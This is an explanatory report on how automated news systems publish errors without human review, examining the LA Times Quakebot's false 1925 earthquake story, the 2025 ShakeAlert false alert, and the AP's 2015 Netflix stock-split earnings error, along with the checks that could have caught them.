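# Errors in automated news publishing and what they show about text generated without review

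## How news is published automatically, and where a person can check it

Automated news publishing is the use of software to write news and release it to readers. Weather forecasters were using it by the late 1990s. Forbes began automating its reports on company earnings in 2011, and the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, did the same in 2014. *Automated Content Production* (Diakopoulos, 2019) recounts this early period, when most newsrooms relied on templates, which are sentences or whole stories that a person writes in advance, with gaps that software fills from data. Since late 2022, publishers have also had cheap access to language models, AI systems that compose text word by word from patterns learned in training, without a fixed template.

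Publishers automate news in large part because they can produce more text. OpenNews' *Choose Your Own Mad Libs* describes how one reporter drafted more than a million words in a month using only templates. Few newsrooms can read that much text that quickly, so a publisher that automates has to decide which text a person will read, and when.

### From source to correction

The Swedish site Klackspark is a typical example of automated news publishing. The local media company Östgöta Media decided to launch it in 2016 to cover every soccer game in the province of Östergötland, including lower-division matches. Diakopoulos interviewed its publisher about how the reports are produced.

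Somebody first has to record who scored. Freelancers used to phone the arenas for results, but suppliers of match-report software have taken over much of that work. A program at the publisher then automatically reads the results from a feed, which is a stream of data or text from an outside source. This step, called ingestion, is fragile. If the supplier changes the data format or a row goes missing, the story may come out wrong or not at all.

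In the next stage, generation, Klackspark's software writes about a hundred words on the goals, the teams' history and their place in the league. According to *How Automated Journalism Works*, a guide from Columbia University's Tow Center, a program at this stage runs statistical tests to find notable events in the data, ranks them by importance and arranges them according to rules that engineers, journalists and linguists develop together. The rules have to spell out what any fan takes for granted, such as that the baseball team with the most runs wins, even if the other team had more hits.

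Formatting adds a headline, a byline and perhaps a picture. The story then goes into the content management system, which runs the news site and can publish the story automatically. Publishing can go wrong even when the text is correct. The BBC produced about 7,000 versions of a story on changing high streets and had no way to exclude any of them from a user's local news, so someone who chose a wide area could have seen the same story many times. Molumby (2020) reports in *Publishing semi-automated content at the BBC* that the team built a lookup tool for readers.

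Other sites, apps and aggregators may then republish the story automatically through syndication. The original publisher doesn't control those copies, which complicates the last stage, correction. Someone has to notice the error, change the story and get the copies changed. An engineer also has to repair whatever caused the error, because until then the program keeps publishing and the next match report will contain it too. Diakopoulos points out the advantage that a single repair fixes all later output.

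### What each kind of generator can get wrong

Lede AI, an American company, sells template software that writes up high school games. Its co-founder Jay Allred explained the method in a 2023 radio interview, On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*. The program sorts a result into a scenario, such as a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, picks a prewritten text for that scenario and fills in the variables. He said that a person wrote every word and two more people checked it, so the output is accurate "as long as the data is accurate."

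Most of the risk is that this condition will not hold. A template cannot produce a quotation, name or event that neither its author nor the feed supplied, but it will repeat any false number in the feed in a well-formed sentence. It can print a variable where a team's mascot should be, as Lede AI's did. It can also apply a rule to a case its author never considered, as when a stock split caused an error in a 2015 AP story about Netflix. And it leaves out whatever is missing from the data. Diakopoulos gives the hypothetical example of stadium rafters collapsing during a soccer match, which a routine match template has no sentence to describe. Many template errors are shared faults, meaning that one defect in a feed, template or program puts the same error into many stories.

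A language model can instead rewrite a source text, such as a press release, the transcript of a council meeting or another outlet's article. It carries over the errors in the source and can add new ones. It may credit a quotation to the wrong speaker, or drop the qualification that made a claim true. It may also hallucinate, that is, produce a fluent statement that is false or that the source does not support. The Washington Post found misattributed quotes and misinterpreted facts in internal tests of an AI podcast service but released it anyway, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026). Any type of error is possible with this method, and the only safeguard is that a checker can compare the new text with its source.

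When a language model writes from a prompt alone, that safeguard is also lost. The model has only the prompt and the patterns from its training, and it can get anything wrong, including whether a person or an event exists. It has no data feed that could introduce errors, but without one it can only guess at this morning's news. An editor who wants to check the text has to research the subject from scratch. Business Insider had a similar problem in 2025 with two first-person essays under the byline "Margaux Blanchard" that appeared to be AI-written. It is unclear how the writer produced them. The site removed them because it could not verify the person behind the byline, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*.

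Errors from older statistical systems were easy to spot. Diakopoulos reproduces a machine summary of a Formula One race so garbled that any editor would have noticed. Current models write clean prose whether or not the content is true, so reading to see if the text makes sense is now a weak check on accuracy. This matters because hallucinated claims were 8.2 times more likely in AI-generated newspaper articles than in human-written ones, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026).

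### Where a person can stand

A person can first check automated news before any story is generated. For the 2019 British general election, the BBC prepared a results template covering all 650 constituencies, and several levels of editors had to approve it. Molumby found that the editors were easiest to convince with examples, including old election data run through the template. The Norwegian News Agency went through 70 or 80 versions of its soccer software before going live. This kind of work can settle the wording and logic, but it can't ensure that figures arriving later are correct. It has no real counterpart for a language model, because nobody has seen the model's sentences in advance.

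A person can also read every story before release. BBC sub-editors did so on election night, checking the text against the source data because there was no reporter to ask. The AP started the same way in 2014. Beaujon's *AP's robot-written stories have arrived* reported that people checked all the first earnings stories. Only this arrangement gives someone a chance to catch a one-off error in any given story before the public sees it, and that chance depends on how closely the person reads. At the BBC, editors' trust grew with the number of stories they read, much as it would with a reliable reporter. Molumby counts that as a success, and it did help the tool spread, but trust also makes it easier for editors to start skimming.

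Checking a sample of stories takes far less work than checking them all. RADAR, a British project that localises stories from public data, had four writers who could produce fifteen templates a week. Each template yielded about 250 local versions, for up to 3,750 stories a week. Staff checked about one in ten by hand. A sample that size will probably expose a defect that runs through a whole batch, but a wrong figure for a single town has a nine-in-ten chance of being published unchecked.

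A hold rule directs attention better by automatically stopping a story and sending it to a person when a value looks implausible. The AP checks for wild anomalies, such as a 90 percent fall in a share price, and has a way to alert an editor. Diakopoulos notes that subtler manipulation of the data could still get through. Every hold rule has this weakness, because it stops only the kinds of error that somebody foresaw. The Norwegian agency took a blunter approach for soccer and produced no automatic stories about matches with exceptional features.

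Some newer outlets use software for the checks a person would otherwise do. At Redazione Zero, an Italian general-news site, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own) select and write the stories. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes how separate AI verifiers check each article and block it if they detect a fault. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not approve stories.

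People get involved at Redazione Zero only after publication. Readers can challenge an article and get a response within 48 hours, and Salmeri decides on corrections. The site has published four corrections, one of them over a misinterpreted fact-check, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*. That small number covers only the errors that somebody noticed. Handling complaints can limit the damage from an error, but only after some readers have already seen it.

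### Unattended publishing, and review on paper

Unattended publishing means releasing machine-written text without a person reading that item first, even if someone carefully approved the template it came from. Publishers sometimes choose this deliberately. Reuters and Bloomberg send automatic earnings headlines to stock traders, and these headlines would lose most of their value if they had to wait for a person to read them. Reuters backs up its automation with duplicate systems and, in some cases, a human fallback.

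Politico, the American political news organisation, breached its agreement with its staff by publishing AI-written text without human review. It ran AI-written "Live Summaries" on its homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. An arbitrator found that no human had edited them and that factual errors stayed uncorrected, according to the staff union's account in Press Gazette. The union contract required human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, but the summaries ran outside the normal content system. Politico has since agreed not to revive them and to shut down a report-writing tool that also lacked editorial review, according to NABET-CWA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*.

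Nominal review is harder to recognise, because someone is still responsible for the stories. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) found that one reporter produced most of the business site Quartz in October 2026, at more than 50 stories a day. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes to produce and check each story. Careful verification of each one is very unlikely at that pace, though the pace doesn't prove that any went out unread. A byline doesn't show that anyone read the text either. Ryan Merket puts his name on every story at RuntimeWire, an AI-based American technology site, because he is responsible for them all, and he told Kahn that his job includes "deciding what can be published automatically."

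Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees AI policy at Czech Television, doubts that this exemption will work well in practice. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, she says that reviewers can easily skip the citations. Reviewers also get tired, and the Indian news site Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted text its staff have to review.

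### What newsrooms automate in 2026

In 2017, eleven of fourteen news agencies in one survey were using or developing automated content, mostly for finance and sports. By 2026 automation of some kind is close to universal, though much of it doesn't produce finished stories for readers. The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 digital leaders from 51 countries and territories for its trends report, and 97% called back-end automation important, a category that covers transcription, help with copyediting and the tagging of articles. Headline generators are also common, and many sites carry automatic summaries. In *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*, Abramo (2026) reports that only a fifth of nearly 1,900 journalists now say they don't use AI, down from a third a year earlier. Neither of the last two surveys measures how much text is published without a person reading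 it first.

Large publishers differ in what they let AI do. The New York Times does not let AI write articles. Reuters uses a tool, FactGenie, that pulls key facts from press releases for 150 journalists, who verify them before sending alerts. Around the end of 2025, Business Insider began a pilot in which AI writes executives' obituaries, politics briefs and lottery news under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk", and editors oversee the results. *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* (Tani, 2026) reported that a reporting fellowship at the Cleveland Plain Dealer involved filing notes to an AI writing tool instead of writing the stories.

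The outlets that automate most are small. A database of AI projects in journalism lists about 30 newsrooms that have built their whole workflow around AI, with widely varying human involvement. At Montreal's Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief, who is the only human hire, verifies every draft. Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona publishes routine items automatically, but its founder edits and fact-checks each report on a town hall meeting. Moj Kraj in Croatia covers more than 124 localities and scores about 100 drafts a day, of which 20 to 30 score high enough to be published.

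Automated publishing could also grow fastest in local news. Daily News, an American company that opened in October 2026, lets anyone it approves run a town publication filled with AI-written articles, many based on transcripts of public meetings. It had 45 publications by early December, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news*, and its founder expects to cover thousands of communities within months. Eleven of the 45 carry a notice that the paper "has no local editor yet."

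## The false earthquake story of 2017 and the false alert of 2025

On 21 June 2017, the Los Angeles Times published a story reporting a magnitude 6.8 earthquake from 1925 as new. The story was written by Quakebot, a template program the paper had used for about five years. The paper's stated practice was for an editor to read every Quakebot story before publication, but probably no one read this one. In December 2025, another false story, this time under a reporter's name, described an earthquake that never happened.

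### How Quakebot worked

Ken Schwencke, a journalist and programmer at the paper, built Quakebot to run on emails from the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that monitors earthquakes. The agency sends these automatically when its sensors detect a quake. Quakebot extracted the magnitude, place, time and depth, then checked the magnitude against a threshold that rose with distance, from 2.5 in Los Angeles County to 3.0 in the rest of California, 4.5 elsewhere in the United States and 6.0 abroad. If the quake met the threshold, the program put the figures into a story template.

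The story then waited in the content management system for an editor to review and publish it (Slate, 2014). The editor had to decide whether the quake was worth reporting and, if the nearest town was obscure, name a better-known city instead. Schwencke kept stories as drafts partly to guard against bad data, because he knew that a big quake far away could set off false reports of small local quakes, which the USGS soon withdrew.

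Human review could be very quick. When a quake near Westwood woke Schwencke at 6:25 a.m. on 17 March 2014, he found the story already written, glanced over it and published it in about three minutes. The story appeared three minutes before the Los Angeles Daily News's and nine before LA Weekly's, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday's quake*.

In Business Insider's 2014 article *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles For Him*, Schwencke explained that Quakebot published by itself if a magnitude 6.0 quake hit Los Angeles and sent reports of anything smaller to the copy desk. There is a case for this, since editors may be taking cover after a quake that size. But it meant that no person had to read the stories that would do the most harm if they were false.

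### 21 June 2017

The real earthquake struck on 29 June 1925, killed 13 people and wrecked much of Santa Barbara. According to Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California*, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the USGS that its database had the wrong location for the earthquake. The agency's spokesman said the location was off by six miles. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered the new location correctly, and the USGS web pages showed it correctly, but the email system changed the year from 1925 to 2025 and treated the revised record as a new event.

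Egill Hauksson, a Caltech seismologist, blamed Unix time, a computer clock that counts seconds from the start of 1970, and said that 1925 had "wrapped around" to become 2025. That can't be the whole explanation, because Unix time represents dates before 1970 as negative numbers, and a standard 32-bit counter that wrapped around would have turned June 1925 into August 2061. A shift of exactly a hundred years looks more like software that kept only the last two digits of the year and then assigned the wrong century.

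USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the agency's public list of serious errors, puts the false email at 4:49 p.m. The Times published a story and a tweet at 4:52. Anchorage Daily News' *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday — by mistake* (2017), which draws on Washington Post reporting, puts that one minute after the alert. Other automated accounts sent dozens of tweets. The USGS soon announced on Twitter that the alert was false and posted a fuller statement on its website within half an hour. It sent a corrective email only about an hour after the false one, so a program that relied on the emails alone would have received no correction until then.

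The Times was faster. Its change log, which the press-ethics site iMediaEthics reproduced, includes a 4:55 p.m. update calling the report erroneous. That puts the time to detection, from publication until someone able to correct the error learned of it, at three minutes at most. *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake*, an AP report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, says the paper retracted the story after 20 minutes. The log is the better evidence, and LAist's *L.A. Times' 'Quakebot' Erroneously Reports Massive Earthquake From 1925* also describes an almost immediate retraction. The AP may have counted the time until the tweet was deleted.

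### Whether an editor read it

When the Times deleted the tweet, it told followers that the post had been "an automated tweet," indicating that no one had read it before it went out.

The evidence conflicts on whether an editor reviewed the story before publication. The Washington Post reported that the Times had published it automatically. A Times spokesperson told iMediaEthics that "an editor reviews each Quakebot before it is published," but was describing the general practice and did not say that an editor had read this story. The 2014 exception for large quakes would explain automatic publication, but Santa Barbara is some 90 miles from Los Angeles and the rule may have changed by 2017. The timing doesn't settle the question either, because Schwencke had needed only about three minutes to check and publish the Westwood story.

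The 2017 story was most likely published without review. If an editor did read it, the error may have been hard to catch. The Westwood post of 2014 gave the weekday and the time of day but not the year. If the template was still the same in 2017, an editor would have had to open the original email to see "2025".

### What would have stopped it

The date was the easiest thing to check. The email gave the earthquake a date eight years in the future, and a single line of code could have held back any story with a future date. If that line had also held back stories about earthquakes more than a few hours old, it could have caught old records that came through with their true dates.

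Checking the USGS website would also have exposed the error, because the quake never appeared there as a new event. But that check would have worked in 2017 only because the fault was in the email system. When the agency's detection software makes a mistake, the false quake usually goes to both the website and the email list.

The most general check was whether anyone had felt shaking. AP's *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report* pointed out that people who feel a quake usually post about it in large numbers before the official alert. Millions of people would have felt a magnitude 6.8 quake. The Times later explained that the Los Angeles area would have felt the shaking before the emails arrived, so the absence of shaking gave its own staff some evidence that the report was false. A lack of reports is weaker evidence when a quake is small or far out at sea.

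The BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded* reported that news organisations across the country received the email but that few reacted to it, because of the 2025 date. It doesn't say how many newsrooms the BBC asked. Reporters searched for information after the alert and found none. Many were used to starting their coverage from these emails, which carry a warning that no seismologist has reviewed them. The journalists who held back received the same email as Quakebot, but they read the date or looked for a second source.

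### Earlier false quakes, and what changed

Schwencke acknowledged in 2014 that Quakebot sometimes drafted a story from a false alert. Those drafts were not necessarily published, and Gizmodo's *Robot Journalist Accidentally Reports on Earthquake* called the 2017 story the program's first known major error after hundreds of reports.

Quakebot had other chances to publish false stories. On 29 and 30 May 2015, waves from deep earthquakes near Alaska and Japan led the USGS to report several quakes in northern and central California that had not happened, including a magnitude 5.1 near Lewiston and a 5.5 near Ukiah. NBC Bay Area's *USGS Mistakenly Reports 5.1-Magnitude Earthquake Near Redding, Calif* quoted a local officer who said nobody had called to report feeling the first of them. A duty seismologist quickly deleted the events, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching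 email subscribers. No false Quakebot story from those two days has come to light. The Lewiston and Ukiah reports were both below magnitude 6.0, so under the 2014 rule any drafts would have gone to an editor.

Old or artificial data has been published as news in other ways. In March 2020 a USGS analyst accidentally released data on a false magnitude 5.5 earthquake in northern California while saving it for later study. In 2015 a test at a tsunami warning centre put a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Puerto Rico on the USGS website for about ten minutes. According to the Route Fifty article, John Vidale, who directed the Pacific Northwest's earthquake network, told the trade publication GCN that officials running a training exercise had once sent an alert for a magnitude 8 earthquake in southern California because they forgot to switch to training settings. The dates in such alerts may look normal,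 so a date check wouldn't necessarily stop them.

After the 2017 error, the USGS changed its software. Robert de Groot, of its early warning programme, told iMediaEthics that the agency had also added a "human element", so that a person would have to confirm such alerts. The Times corrected its story and explained the software bug to readers by the next day, but it doesn't seem to have announced any change to Quakebot. The Reynolds Journalism Institute lists Quakebot among the automated tools that the Times data journalist Casey Miller uses to track disasters.

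### The Nevada alert of December 2025

ShakeAlert, the USGS early warning system for the US West Coast, is designed to detect the first signs of an earthquake and give people a few seconds' notice before strong shaking arrives. Its network has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington, and it also uses stations in Nevada (Graff, 2025, *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*).

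At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Dayton, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred. People around San Francisco Bay, some 180 miles away, received phone alerts telling them to drop, cover and hold on.

To guard against this, the system needs data from at least four sensors, about 20 kilometres apart, before it issues an alert, as its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, explained in Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). A passing truck might disturb one station but is unlikely to disturb four. That morning, the readings from five stations appeared consistent. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced three of them to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the system's processing centres. The fourth came from a broken seismometer, and the fifth from a station in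 a built-up area that had picked up local noise.

Requiring four sensors protects against error only if the sensors fail independently. Here three had failed for a common reason, but the software counted them as separate detections, so it needed only one more bad reading to reach four, and it received two. Other safeguards are supposed to filter out such signals, but the USGS concluded that they "proved insufficient." Angie Lux, a scientist who works on the system at Berkeley, said the system should have discarded the bad data.

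By design, people checked the alert after it had gone out. Seismologists, who are on duty around the clock, examined the data and found no earthquake. The USGS had removed the event from its website by 8:20 a.m., according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). Operators then temporarily disconnected some of the Nevada stations, and the agency is changing how its software handles false triggers. Five members of Congress from California wrote to the USGS to ask what checks an anomalous reading has to pass before the public gets an alert (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The agency's January explanation covers these checks only in general terms.

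### How newsrooms handled it

Reuters reported the earthquake as real, though it hadn't happened. Khanna (2025), in *Magnitude 5.9 earthquake strikes Dayton, Nevada, USGS says*, wrote two sentences from Bengaluru giving the magnitude, place and depth, all accurately attributed to the USGS. Quakebot could have produced almost the same text. The byline suggests that a person handled the story, but that person apparently relied only on the source a program would have used.

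The story then spread through syndication. The Indian site ThePrint republished it automatically, with a notice disclaiming responsibility for the content. The Malaysian newspaper The Star still had the Reuters story on its website, uncorrected, about three weeks later. Reuters published the truth the same day as the false story, in *USGS says report of Nevada earthquake was a false detection*, and ThePrint carried that too. But it was a separate item, so readers of the first story had no way to know about the second.

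For their follow-up, Reuters journalists contacted police agencies near the supposed epicentre, and none had felt any shaking. Calling them before publication would have raised serious doubts about the first story. The longer version, published by KSL as *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error*, wrongly says that this was probably the first time the USGS had issued a completely bogus quake report. The agency's own errata list several from earlier years. The alert was, however, the first false alarm from ShakeAlert, which had issued more than 170 alerts since 2019, according to The Washington Times (2025).

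Other outlets handled the false alert better. The web address of the Fox 5 DC page still contains "quake strikes nevada", so the station probably reported the quake as real and then rewrote the story on the same page. Anyone who follows an old link now gets the correct version. The Los Angeles Times covered the event as a false alarm, in a story that the Las Vegas Review-Journal also ran, as *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*.

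A fully automated newsroom product did worse a few months later. SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026) reports that the USGS detection system listed a string of false quakes in northern California on the evening of 23 March 2026, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. The "CA Earthquake Bot" from McClatchy, which owns the Sacramento Bee, wrote stories about several of them. The USGS quickly removed the events, but SFist's *Sacramento Bee's AI-Generated Earthquake and Wildfire News Needs Some Work* (2026) found that the Bee's stories were still online days later, with links to USGS pages that no longer existed.

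That same week the Bee's wildfire bot wrongly reported a fire in Ventura County, California, apparently because of a mix-up with Valencia County, New Mexico, where a 500-acre fire had just broken out. The state fire agency told the paper, which removed the report and apologised. Nobody seems to have contacted the paper about the earthquake reports. The two bots were publishing dozens of posts a day, under a note that described only the templates, not the stories, as "created, reviewed and edited" by journalists.

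### When seconds matter

A ShakeAlert warning is useful only if it arrives before the shaking, and a person checking it would use up the few seconds it is meant to provide. The USGS has found that stricter automatic tests block reports of real earthquakes as well as false ones. One false alarm in more than 170 alerts is a rate below 0.6 percent, which many people would accept for a warning that might save their lives. "Nobody dropped the ball," de Groot said of the Nevada alert, and in a sense he was right, because the system was designed to send alerts without a human decision.

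This excuse doesn't apply to news stories, because the shaking has usually reached readers by the time a newspaper has received an email and published a report. Speed gives the newsroom a lead over its competitors, which was three minutes in 2014, and gives people who have just felt the ground move a quick explanation. That explanation is useful, but people will have felt shaking only if the earthquake is real, and their posts and calls are enough for an editor to confirm it.

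The USGS record suggests roughly how long a cautious program would have to wait before publishing. Seismologists cancelled the false California quakes of March 2012 within 5 minutes, those of August 2012 within 12, and the first of those in May 2015 within 15. The Nevada event was gone after about 14 minutes. A program that waited 15 minutes, and then published only if the quake was still on the USGS website, would have avoided all of these and the 1925 story. Given what happened in 2015, it would have to check the website rather than wait for a deletion email.

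Even then some errors would get through, because the agency's own reviewers make mistakes under time pressure. In April 2012 a duty seismologist missed that software had put an Oregon earthquake in the wrong place, and issued the false location as a reviewed result. It was removed more than 17 minutes after the first posting. Staff in Utah confirmed a nonexistent quake in August 2010 and cancelled it about 35 minutes later.

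A fifteen-minute wait would be hard to defend after a damaging earthquake in a large city, where an editor can find out almost at once whether people felt it. With the small quakes the Sacramento Bee's bot reported, the wait would have done readers almost no harm.

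## The Associated Press earnings stories and the Netflix error of 2015

In July 2014 the AP began using template software to write its stories about earnings, the profits that listed companies report every quarter. Editors read every story at first. By October most of the stories were going straight to the AP's clients without an editor reading them, as the agency had planned from the start. On 15 July 2015 an automated story reported that Netflix, the video streaming company, had missed analysts' forecasts and that its shares had fallen 71% that year. In fact Netflix had beaten the forecasts, and its shares had about doubled.

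### How the system works

AP reporters used to write about 300 earnings stories a quarter by hand. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research now collect the figures the AP wants from press releases, share prices and regulatory filings and enter them into a feed. Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights in Durham, North Carolina, turns the feed into stories. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how Philana Patterson, an AP business editor who had written thousands of earnings stories, worked out the rules with colleagues and Automated Insights' developers.

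A reporter knows roughly when a result is far below expectations, but the program needs an exact range, and another rule for whether a miss belongs in the headline. Patterson said of the planning that "even then you might not think of every variable." The program picks verbs partly at random from an approved list, using "beats" more often than "tops". If Zacks sends more figures later, it writes a new story. The AP's old target was 130 words within 15 to 20 minutes of a press release, while Nieman Reports found that Wordsmith could deliver up to 500 words within a minute of the data's release.

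The AP's output rose to more than 3,000 stories a quarter by early 2015 and more than 4,000 by the end of that year. Many were about companies it had never covered. According to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016), a study by Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu, done with the AP's cooperation, found that the new coverage increased trading in the companies' shares. Investors apparently acted on these stories, so errors in them could cost people money.

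### From reading every story to reading a few

Lou Ferrara, the AP managing editor in charge of the project, began testing in December 2012, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Five reporters later compared the program's drafts with the companies' press releases, checking everything from spelling to calculations. In June 2014, according to Colford's *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, the AP told customers that it would check each story before publication and hoped to move to spot checks once it had fixed any problems.

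Ferrara told Beaujon in July 2014 that some of the first stories had "bugs here and there". Patterson later said that testing had turned up a fair number of errors, which the AP and its two suppliers then worked to prevent. In October 2014 the stories began going directly to the wire, the AP's live service to its clients.

Staff always added their own reporting on 80 companies, and editors reviewed the stories on another 220. Together these made up less than 9% of the roughly 3,500 stories the AP produced each quarter in 2015. The additional work did not always come before release. When FedEx reported a loss, the automated story went out under its usual label and a reporter wrote a separate, fuller one.

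It isn't clear whether Netflix was on either list, but it may well have been, since an AP technology writer covered its results the same day. If it was, the false story went out despite the extra attention.

### 15 July 2015

A stock split replaces each existing share with several new ones. The price of a share drops in proportion, so the company and each investor's holding are worth the same as before. Netflix (2015) announced on 23 June that each share would become seven and that trading at the new price would begin on 15 July. It published its second-quarter results on the afternoon of 15 July.

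Business Insider's *Humans* quotes the sentence that gave the error away: "Netflix shares have decreased 71% since the beginning of the year". The arithmetic is simple. Call the price in January P. By mid-July the price had about doubled to 2P, and the split then divided it by seven:

2P ÷ 7 = 0.286P

If a share price doubles from P in January to 2P and the stock then splits seven for one, the new price is 2P/7, which is 71.4% below P. The correct comparison is with P/7, the January price adjusted for the split, and it gives a rise of 100%.

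Actual prices fit this explanation. In *Correction*, the AP reporter Michael Liedtke put the shares at $107.84 in after-hours trading, up $9.71, so they had closed at $98.13. If that was 71% below their price at the start of the year, they started at about $338. One-seventh of $338 is about $48, and $98 is slightly more than double that.

The split also distorted the comparison with analysts' forecasts. The story compared Netflix's earnings of 6 cents per new share with a forecast of 32 cents per old share. Netflix had earned the equivalent of 42 cents per old share, which was 31% above the forecast, but the story presented the result as 81% below it. A separate survey by the data company FactSet had forecast 4 cents per new share.

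The headline was "Netflix earnings miss Wall Street forecasts", according to Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, and the Los Angeles Times and CNBC carried the story through syndication. The stock split could not distort total profit or revenue, because neither depends on the number of shares.

Fusion and Business Insider credited a Twitter user, @nycsouthpaw, with drawing attention to the error. Netflix shares were up nearly 10% in after-hours trading, which made a story about disappointing results look odd to anyone following the company. It is not known exactly how long the error took to detect, but most sites had the correct earnings comparison by the time Fusion published its account the same day. Nieman Reports later found that uncorrected copies were still online.

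### What caused it

The only evidence that day was the wrong figures and a label on CNBC's copy identifying the story as generated by software. Fusion suggested that the program had probably used forecasts from before the split, but said a reporter might have made the mistake. Ferrara told Fusion that the AP did not yet know the source of the error. Business Insider nevertheless blamed a robot for a mistake that "any thinking human" would hopefully have avoided.

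According to the later account in Nieman Reports, the data that reached Wordsmith did not reflect the split, and Wordsmith had no automatic warning for an implausible figure. Patterson denied that automation was to blame: "If the data's bad you get a bad story." Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) instead blames the algorithm for failing to recognise the split.

Both descriptions fit the facts, and the disagreement is about who should have allowed for splits. Patterson's answer understates the flaw in the program. Comparing share prices six months apart makes sense only if the prices are adjusted for any split in between, and the people who wrote that comparison into the template could have made the program check for one.

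It is still unclear why the data was unadjusted, but timing is a likely reason. The guide reproduces an automated story from January 2015 which reported that Apple's shares had risen 39% in twelve months. Apple had also split its stock 7-for-1 during that period, in June 2014. An unadjusted comparison would have shown a fall of about 80%, so the data had been adjusted. Apple's split was more than seven months old when that story ran, whereas Netflix's had taken effect on the morning of the faulty story.

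### What would have stopped it

A rule that held stories reporting large falls in share price would have caught this one if its threshold were low enough. The AP had such a rule by 2019, but if the threshold was the 90% fall that Diakopoulos mentions, the Netflix story would still have passed. Even the overnight drop in the price of a single share, to one-seventh of its previous level, was only 86%.

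A lower threshold would catch more errors but would also stop true stories. The Associated Press' *Cable One* (2025), an automated story about an American cable company, reported that the company's shares had fallen 63% since January, and nothing suggests this was wrong. A smaller split also produces a much less suspicious number. If a share rises 10% and then splits two for one, the unadjusted comparison shows a fall of 45%. With a three-for-two split, it shows a fall of 27%, which would be ordinary in a bad year.

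Some companies do the opposite and merge their shares, usually because the price has fallen very low. A share that has lost half its value before a one-for-ten merger would appear to have risen 400%. A rule that checked only for falls would miss this error.

Checking for the split itself would have been more reliable. Netflix had announced it three weeks in advance. Somebody at the AP or Zacks could have kept a list of companies with splits that quarter and sent every story about them to an editor, however plausible the figures looked.

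### The service in 2026

The AP still publishes these stories. The Associated Press' *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026), from July, credits the same two suppliers as in 2014.

Netflix split its shares again in 2025, this time ten for one, according to Lewis's *Netflix Earnings* (2026). In October, before the split, the Associated Press' *Netflix* (2025) compared earnings of $5.87 a share with a forecast of $6.89. The next results story, the Associated Press' *Netflix* (2026), compared 56 cents with a forecast of 55 cents. This was correct, as S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026) gives the same two numbers. If the 2015 error had recurred, the story would have used a forecast of about $5.50 and reported earnings far below it.

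This was an easier test than the one in 2015, because the split had taken effect weeks before the results. It also tested only the forecast, because the sentence about the share price since January was missing from the Netflix stories both before and after the second split. That sentence was still in the template in July 2016, when the Associated Press used it in *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts*, and the Cable One story shows that some companies' stories still included it in late 2025.

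### Whether the software made fewer errors than people

AP staff also made a mistake about the 2015 split. Liedtke's story on the Netflix results said the company had split its stock "last week", which the AP corrected because trading at the new price had begun only that Wednesday. The same mistake appears in *Netflix's 2Q earnings top analysts' views*, an AP story published by Fox Business. Its label indicates that a reporter had rewritten an automated version, and its forecasts were correct. The date error was much smaller, since it would not have led anyone to misjudge the company's results.

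The AP has long maintained that automation reduced errors overall. In early 2015 Patterson told White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, that the automated stories had "far fewer errors" than the handwritten ones. Automated Insights made the same claim in nearly the same words in a press release that Poynter (2015) reproduced. Neither Patterson nor the company gave a figure. The AP had invested in Automated Insights, so the company's claim was not independent confirmation.

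Ferrara said in the Columbia Journalism Review guide that the error rate had fallen from about 7% to about 1%, mostly because the software eliminated typos and transposed digits. Patterson, who oversaw all corrections for the business desk, had declined to give Nieman Reports exact figures. Ferrara's numbers are therefore the AP's own rough estimate, with no published method.

The error figures are believable, because people doing sums against the clock transpose digits in a way that software doesn't. But it is unclear what the AP counted as an error. If it counted corrections, which seems likely given Patterson's role, the rate covers only the errors someone noticed. Before automation, the AP wrote about 300 companies, generally the better-known ones. Most of the stories it added were about smaller companies, where fewer readers could spot a mistake, so the recorded rate could have fallen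 somewhat even if the stories were no more accurate.

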